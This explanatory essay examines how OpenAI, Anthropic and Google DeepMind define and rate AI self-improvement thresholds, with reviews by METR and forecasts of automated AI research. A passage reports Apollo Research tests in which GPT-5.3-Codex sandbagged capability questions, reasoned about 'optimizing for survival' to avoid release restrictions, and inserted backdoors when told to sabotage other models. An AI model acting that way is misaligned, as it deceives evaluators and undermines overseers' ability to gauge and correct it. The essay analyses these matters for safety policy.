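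The two levels are also very far apart. Suppose High means doubling research labour, because each researcher gains an assistant about as productive as they are. In Cotra's model, methods then improve about 1.4 times as fast, and the total pace rises by a factor of only about 1.2. For the total pace to rise fivefold, methods would have to improve nine times as fast (½ + 9 × ½ = 5), which would take 81 times as much labour. These figures are rough.

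If a model is rated Critical for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. If a model is rated High, OpenAI only has to have security controls that meet a certain standard, mainly so that it has made progress on security and safety research before reaching Critical.

OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in both of the other categories, and each of those ratings requires the same security standard as a High rating for self-improvement. A High rating for self-improvement would therefore not have added to the safeguards required by the framework's table. This makes it less likely that OpenAI kept the rating below High to avoid extra safeguards. A High rating would still have mattered as a public signal, because OpenAI describes High as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate".

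### The evidence for a rating below High

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it could rule out the model having reached the High threshold for self-improvement, based on two tests.

Monorepo-Bench works like SWE-bench, but uses changes to a large internal OpenAI codebase. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as the two GPT-5.2 models that OpenAI compared it with.

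OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day, such as a training run with strange measurements or a subtle bug. The model gets the code and records from the time and has to explain what went wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, had not reached High either.

Public benchmark results are consistent with this. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, the new model scored 56.8 per cent and its predecessor 56.4. The new model improved much more at using a command line, from 64 to 77.3 per cent on one benchmark, and at operating a desktop computer, from 38.2 to 64.7 per cent.

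A system can help build a model and still fall short of High. GPT-5.3-Codex could save a researcher hours on a chart or a routine bug without being able to solve the problems that hold up a whole project. It worked mostly on the second and third rungs, and OpenAI's staff decided what needed doing.

The rating itself is less secure. The framework defines High by a model's *impact* on all of OpenAI's researchers, but the system card shortens this to "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". A model could meet the first definition without meeting the second. An agent that can do only half of an engineer's tasks, but does them in minutes and in many copies at once, might help a researcher more than a human assistant would. The two tests measure whether the model can do particular tasks, and the comparisons are with models a few months old, although the framework's baseline is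 2024. OpenAI's best evidence of impact was its staff's accounts of how their jobs had changed. These appeared in the launch post, but the self-improvement section of the system card does not discuss them.

OpenAI also required less certainty before rating the model High for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, but the model had passed all three relevant tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and applied the safeguards as a precaution. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release, praised this approach, summarizing it as "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High." It treated self-improvement as the open question. Ruling out High in that category requires good tests, and a 20-problem test is small enough that each problem is worth five percentage points.

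OpenAI later dropped both tests. By the time it released GPT-5.6 Sol, models were nearing the maximum score on Monorepo-Bench, and a review had found that some of the OpenAI-Proof problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. Low scores on OpenAI-Proof were therefore partly due to flaws in the test. This weakens the claim that OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.3-Codex, though it doesn't show that the model had reached that level.

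The system card also includes a result from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. Apollo told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage other models by fine-tuning them, for example by inserting a hidden backdoor. The model scored an average of 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo counted the best of ten attempts, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and it beat expert machine-learning practitioners. This is a large improvement in some of the skills that AI research requires, whereas OpenAI's own two tests showed no improvement. The tasks were short and took place in a simplified setting, so they don't show that the model could do an engineer's job.

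Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, for instance in biology, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. There is no evidence that it did this on the self-improvement tests, but a rating based on low scores is reliable only if the model performs as well as it can.

### Ratings from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

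OpenAI introduced five new tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and used them again in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them:

| Test | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct kernels for OpenAI's own hardware |
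| NanoGPT | Cut the time it takes to train a small language model on one GPU |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Turn a base model into a better one in five hours, choosing the data and the training method |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning problems taken from public competitions |

These tests come much closer to the work of building a successor than Monorepo-Bench did. In PostTrainBench Lite, for example, the score is the share of the performance gap between a base model and its professionally finished version that the agent closes. If the base model gets 20 per cent on a mathematics test, the finished version 60 and the agent's version 50, the agent scores 0.75. A second model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a score of zero if it finds any.

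GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems (78.05 per cent). It clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol but fell below the score OpenAI had chosen to indicate High. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small model. OpenAI cautioned that this did not show that Astra could design and run training at the largest scale, and it placed Astra below High for self-improvement.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, found improvement on all the tests but complained that OpenAI had done "a poor job of explaining how to interpret" the results, leaving it unclear what score would have required a response. An agent that fixes 32 of 41 bugs that held up experienced researchers for hours or days is arguably already a very useful assistant, and OpenAI's account of the test does not explain why High should require more than that.

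The rating also described a model that OpenAI was already surpassing. The same commentary quotes OpenAI as saying that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, six days before it published Astra's system card, and that the new model's performance on its benchmarks was "unprecedented". The Preparedness Framework covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public normally learns of a rating when a model is released.

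On 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). By OpenAI's definition, a model rated High helps each of the company's researchers as much as a good research engineer would. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for High and on how self-improvement could cause harm. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described the release to customers as "A new standard for professional work".

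### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI writes the thresholds, chooses most of the tests, sets the scores that count as warning signs and decides the rating. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and it can consider evidence other than the scores. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

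*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI certifies itself. It points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. Outside groups also tested GPT-6 Astra's biological and cyber capabilities, but all the self-improvement results OpenAI reported came from its own five tests.

According to its framework, OpenAI relies on in-house tests partly because it releases models often and needs automated tests that it can repeat quickly. It brings in outsiders when a release seems to warrant deeper testing and suitable testers are available. OpenAI justified the debugging test by arguing that bugs waste a lot of computing power and researchers' time, and that progress in finding them may be an early sign of wider research ability. Failures from OpenAI's own experiments are also more realistic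 than public puzzles, and only OpenAI has the records. But it could show those records to an outside evaluator in confidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 shows that a company can let outsiders examine its research.

The essay's other objections concern the Critical level. The slower of its two signs is a fivefold pace of progress sustained for "several" months. If that means six months, the sign appears only after two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate, or six or seven generations of models. The essay puts the figure at about three years and notes that Anthropic used a doubling instead. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation or said how many months "several" is. OpenAI's other sign, a superhuman research scientist, could appear much earlier, but detecting it requires a test of research judgment, and people set the problem and the scoring in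 all five tests used for GPT-6 Astra.

The essay instead proposes a halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly 20 times the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which was already near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The independent body would be an improvement, but a long horizon on software tasks does not show how fast AI research is progressing.

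The High level has drawn less criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the 2025 version, calls the level "not too high" for self-improvement and says that models below it are not frightening in this respect.

GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, where the framework also calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI encrypted the model's weights, restricted access to them, monitored the model's use inside the company, and paused any internal work that broke the new rules until the work complied. It then released the model. A Critical rating for self-improvement could likewise lead to a pause of weeks rather than a lasting stop.

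### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI had also set goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. GPT-6 Astra's system card came out in September 2026, but its self-improvement section does not mention the intern. The results in that section suggest that Astra could do many of an intern's tasks, such as tracking down a bug or tuning a small training run. An intern is less skilled than a mid-career engineer, so Astra could have met the intern goal while staying below High. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High in November, which makes it easier to argue that OpenAI reached the intern goal, at most about two months late.

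The 2028 goal is harder to reconcile with the framework. An automated researcher good enough to replace OpenAI's own scientists would come close to "fully automated AI R&D", the company's description of Critical. If OpenAI meets the goal and the model is Critical, the framework will require the company to stop development unless it has already specified adequate safeguards.

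## Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included a threshold for automated AI research since October 2024. The company has reworded it four times, most recently in July 2026. On 10 November 2026, a week before OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, Anthropic told investors that it had met the latest version.

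### From copying itself to doing research

Anthropic (2023) introduced the policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models and were based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The higher ASLs covered AI systems that nobody had built yet, and Anthropic acknowledged that this involved "building the airplane while flying it".

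The 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. The nearest equivalent concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without people. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how Anthropic measured this for Claude 3. The model would cross the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, where a pass meant succeeding in one attempt out of ten. IAPS objected that such a threshold is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

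In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt further testing. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the dangers, and now thought that abilities at that level did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

The same revision added the threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's ability to assess the risks. It also thought automated AI research might give early warning of automation in other sciences.

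Anthropic also stopped committing to particular tests in advance. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, which left much more to judgment. The company thought fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold into two levels so each could have its own safeguards. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would reach "AI R&D-4", and one that could dramatically accelerate AI development would reach "AI R&D-5". At the lower level, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had addressed them. At that level, Anthropic was more concerned about sabotage by AI systems working inside the company than about theft of the model's weights.

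### Surveys in place of tests

At first, Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests whose pass marks corresponded to hours of expert work. In one, the model had to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, made the program about 16 times as fast, well above the fourfold pass mark. Its results on the other AI research tests were at or near the pass marks. Low scores could have ruled out that a model had crossed the threshold, but high scores could not show that it had, because a researcher's job includes much that the tests leave out.

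For the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic therefore surveyed 18 employees, mostly heavy users of Claude Code, about how much the model increased their productivity. Their median estimate was 100 per cent and their mean was 220 per cent. None thought the model could completely automate an entry-level research or engineering job. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 16 employees gave estimates from 30 to 700 per cent, again with a median of 100.

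METR's 2025 trial showed that productivity estimates like these are unreliable, but the rating depended more on the question about replacement. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This meant it would do much of the safety analysis required at AI R&D-4 without first having to decide whether a model had reached that level. The approach was sensible because the threshold was hard to measure, but it left the public less sure whether AI had crossed it.

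### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey

The survey was also the main evidence in the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines the survey closely. METR saw the survey questions and summaries of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers.

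The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could directly replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 employees initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been predicting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

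METR's original review listed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and published both the original review and an updated one that leaves out the issue.

The available answers were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent, so the results would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40 per cent or at 1 per cent. Even unanimous answers therefore could not support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage.

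METR also thought the survey might have encouraged low answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, its introduction called it one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so it could catch only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these people, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

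Even a much better survey would have left a gap, because Anthropic was asking about only one kind of danger. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. The AI would not have replaced the researchers, and this is well short of full automation on the ladder of involvement, but progress could still become dramatically faster.

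METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests showed limits to the model's abilities, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

The arrangement let Anthropic veto publication of METR's review, but Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing from the text. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to the removal of sensitive information, and by November its agreement for the next review gave Anthropic only that right.

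### The three wordings of 2026

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after saying that AI R&D-4 was becoming hard to rule out, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new threshold no longer mentioned an entry-level researcher. Instead, the policy set a single threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic had reworded the threshold twice more by July.

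| Version | What crosses the threshold | What crossing it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | No threshold for AI research; the nearest is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without people | ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or cause dramatic acceleration in effective scaling | Stronger security, possibly ASL-4 or higher, and further safety assurances |
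| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels | For the entry-level researcher, ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment; for dramatic acceleration, at least ASL-4 security |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Anthropic's own plans for security, monitoring and alignment, with stricter measures recommended to the whole industry |
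| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | As in February |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | As in February |

The February wording, "compressing two years into one", could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the first. The distinction matters because the median employee in both surveys had already reported a doubling of productivity. In Cotra's model, productivity has to rise perhaps tenfold for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance.

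That April's revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also added the condition about replacing staff. Models meet it if they could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is a much higher threshold than replacing one junior researcher, and is close to the top rung of the ladder.

The other route, through faster progress, is easier to reach because people can still be doing much of the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out what Anthropic has to judge:

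1. **Pace.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double two rates: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. **Cause.** It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
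3. **Direction.** If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means gaining 81-fold in one year rather than 18-fold.

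The July revision added the comparison with the fastest earlier rate. Under the April wording, the threshold could have counted as crossed even if progress stayed steady or slowed, provided it would have been dramatically slower still without AI. Anthropic decided that this case should not count, because if other factors kept slowing progress as fast as AI sped it up, there would be little reason to expect runaway progress.

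In the examples below, the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much is 1. The last two columns consider only the pace.

| Situation | Pace without AI's help | Actual pace | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | Met | Not met |
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 2 | Met | Met |
| More chips do half the speeding up | 1.5 | 2 | Not met | Not met |

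The July version also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could lead" to it. AI's causal role still only has to be plausible. Anthropic wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and had proved difficult to put into practice.

Critics had reason to be suspicious of the timing. Anthropic stopped using the entry-level researcher as a benchmark while it was struggling to show that Claude could not replace one. The July changes then made the threshold harder for a model to meet, a week before the date that Anthropic's next risk report would cover. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a commentary on the February rewrite, that the requirements had "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

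This is not clear evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold. Reaching AI R&D-4 would have added few obligations, because Anthropic had applied ASL-3 protections to its strongest models since May 2025 and was already writing the sabotage reports. The reason for the July change also makes sense, because an AI that only makes up for a slowdown is not causing an intelligence explosion. Most importantly, Anthropic declared the stricter version met four months later. But it did remove a warning level that current models were close to reaching, without replacing it. The policy says only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

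### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers both faster research and full automation. Its first version, from May 2024, gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. In Cotra's model, that would double the overall pace of progress, so Google's example was about as demanding as Anthropic's doubling, although it sounds higher.

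In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. If "any team" means at least one, this is much easier to reach than Anthropic's condition, which covers the entire research staff. If it means every team, the two are similar, except that Anthropic allows the AI to cost up to five times as much. Google DeepMind calls for tighter security around model weights at both levels, and the tightest at the automation level.

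### What happens when Anthropic crosses the line

The February 2026 rewrite changed the consequences of crossing a threshold as well as the wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In principle, Anthropic would have had to stop if its safeguards were not ready.

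Since February 2026, the policy has kept Anthropic's own plans separate from its recommendations for all developers. When AI research reaches the threshold, the company plans to:

- complete ambitious, unconventional research projects on security;
- log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems;
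- examine Claude's behaviour systematically, including by studying its internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together.

The recommendations for the industry are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic warns that by then AI might be producing much of the evidence about its own safety, and might be able to manipulate that evidence. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally.

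Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, says some people will probably be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It also notes that the old policy always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

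In a second commentary, Mowshowitz replied that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both descriptions can be right, since Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy and people could still reasonably have treated a published commitment as more than a description of current plans.

Anthropic still promises to pause development in two cases. If it has or is about to have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic must match their precautions and delay development until it does. Neither case covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation the company said it was preparing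 for.

### The August report and METR's second review

Anthropic's next risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in mid-August 2026. It covers the company's models as of 15 July and includes a section on the revised threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, observes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction", because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

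By then the main evidence had shifted from what staff thought a model could do to how fast models were improving. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding things up considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

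METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" is accurate, but it doesn't show readers how close the company was to its own threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. METR nevertheless thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

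The disagreement in May had been about whether the evidence could support the conclusion at all. By November, METR and Anthropic were arguing over a few hundredths on an indicator that nobody could measure that precisely. METR also had much better access this time, although it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative for its separate estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz had a different complaint about the August report, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

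Assessments of newer models shifted in the same way. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire Anthropic filled in, and an interview with an employee who tracks the company's AI research capabilities. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days, including one in which the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. METR called the assessment preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

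### What Anthropic told investors

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the planned scale: the company would sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for roughly $56 billion to $63 billion. A company in this position has to tell investors about important risks, and Anthropic's account of its threshold changed with each of the first three versions of the prospectus:

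- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It stated that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but that it had not judged any current model to exceed it.
- **10 November:** It said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

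Four days before the last of these, Cotra had reached a similar conclusion after reading METR's findings and the policy. But only a day before it, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

The two statements are compatible, as Zinner explains, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The July wording lets Anthropic act on progress it expects as well as progress it observes. This is sensible because benchmark trends show the results of research that has already taken place, so a company that waited for them would make its safety decisions too late. Anthropic's admission that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards strengthens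 this argument.

A forecast is harder for outsiders to check, however. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the material that METR could not publish. The company had more than one reason to disclose the forecast, since hiding a known risk could bring legal trouble and faster research appeals to people buying its shares. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November version, noted that the disclosure both supported Anthropic's claim to a technical lead and warned investors that safety constraints might slow its business.

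According to the same report, Anthropic told investors it had no plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models on its own without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. In the 10 November version, Anthropic warned that as Claude sped up the company's work, the company might "lose visibility" into some processes, which could become difficult for any group of people to understand and control.

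It is unclear how much the determination obliges Anthropic to do. One of the policy's firmest requirements is an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the threshold has been met only because of future models, the company could argue that no existing model triggers the requirement. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

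## Definitions of full automation from outside the companies

On 10 November 2026, the day Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably be able to replace an AI company's researchers in 2027. For most of that year, the group's main forecast had been about replacing programmers. Other outsiders also considered more than coding, asking how much AI research would slow down without its human staff, or who decides what an AI system should improve.

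### From programmers to researchers

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario's first milestones were a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher. The project later added a milestone for white-collar work as a whole and an easier coding milestone, which appears in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

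| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman coder | A company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has engineers, each far faster than its best engineer at the coding that AI research needs |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI |
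| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work |

A superhuman coder could build any experiment quickly and still be poor at choosing which ones to build. Choosing experiments would then limit the pace of research, by Amdahl's law. The project's statistical model therefore treats the automation of coding and of "research taste" (research judgment) as separate stages, with coding first.

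Even the coding milestone is hard to date. The original model dated it by estimating the time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this a huge weakness, because nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite horizon is.

They preferred to extrapolate uplift, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive and the doubling takes six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. Uplift is closer to what the definition is about, though the forecaster still has to decide how much of it an Automated Coder would provide.

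### The forecasts up to November 2026

The group's forecast dates changed a lot within a year. According to Briefly's *Forecast*, the model's date for the superhuman coder was February 2032. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

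The forecasts changed most in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50 per cent. In the November update, the group put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent and called for a pause or a substantial slowdown across the industry.

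Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
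| Continue the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much uplift each further gain in general capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look because they rely heavily on evidence from one company. Some of that evidence consists of employees' estimates of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too high. The earliest date is also the least secure. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, an acceleration of 1.7 by November had less than a 4 per cent chance, so the date is based on a small and unusual set of runs. When the group also required the runs to match a lower estimate for May, the predicted dates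 moved later. The group published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Mowshowitz also thought much of the change was late, because the companies had been describing their internal pace for months and a report from inside Anthropic should not have been such a surprise.

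### Cotra's test

Ajeya Cotra proposed that AI research is fully automated if dismissing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 per cent.

Cotra called the 25 per cent "pretty arbitrary", and Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, replaced the single line with a scale in April. The reason was practical. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple the forecast. The scale has three points:

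- **Adequacy**: without people, AI makes at least some progress, however slow.
- **Parity**: removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people.
- **Supremacy**: removing the people would speed progress up.

Farming has not reached even the first of these. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100 per cent if people stopped farming, because the machines would stand idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other. Chess is at the other end of the scale, since a human partner now only wastes a chess computer's resources.

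Parity resembles Bostrom's crossover, the point after which a system's own work drives most of its improvement, but its definition includes a way to measure the contributions of AI and people. Suppose AI doubles a company's pace, but its agents would make no progress alone. Removing the AI would halve progress, while removing the people would stop it, so the company has not reached parity. Cotra places the 25 per cent test somewhat beyond parity because people may still be much better at some important tasks when parity arrives.

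The Superhuman AI Researcher is closer to parity than to Cotra's 25 per cent test. If a company's AI alone could keep up 60 per cent of the company's present pace, and the best human researchers without AI could manage only 50 per cent, the company would prefer the AI. But dismissing its staff would still cut its progress by 40 per cent, so the AI would fail Cotra's test. "Replacing the researchers" can therefore mean either outperforming people who have no AI or doing nearly as well as people and AI together.

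In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because agents working without people would get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. Cotra was not certain, since agents could already run for long periods, instruct other agents and leave notes for one another. Tens of thousands of them might make a little progress over several years, despite writing a lot of bad code. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity might take another couple.

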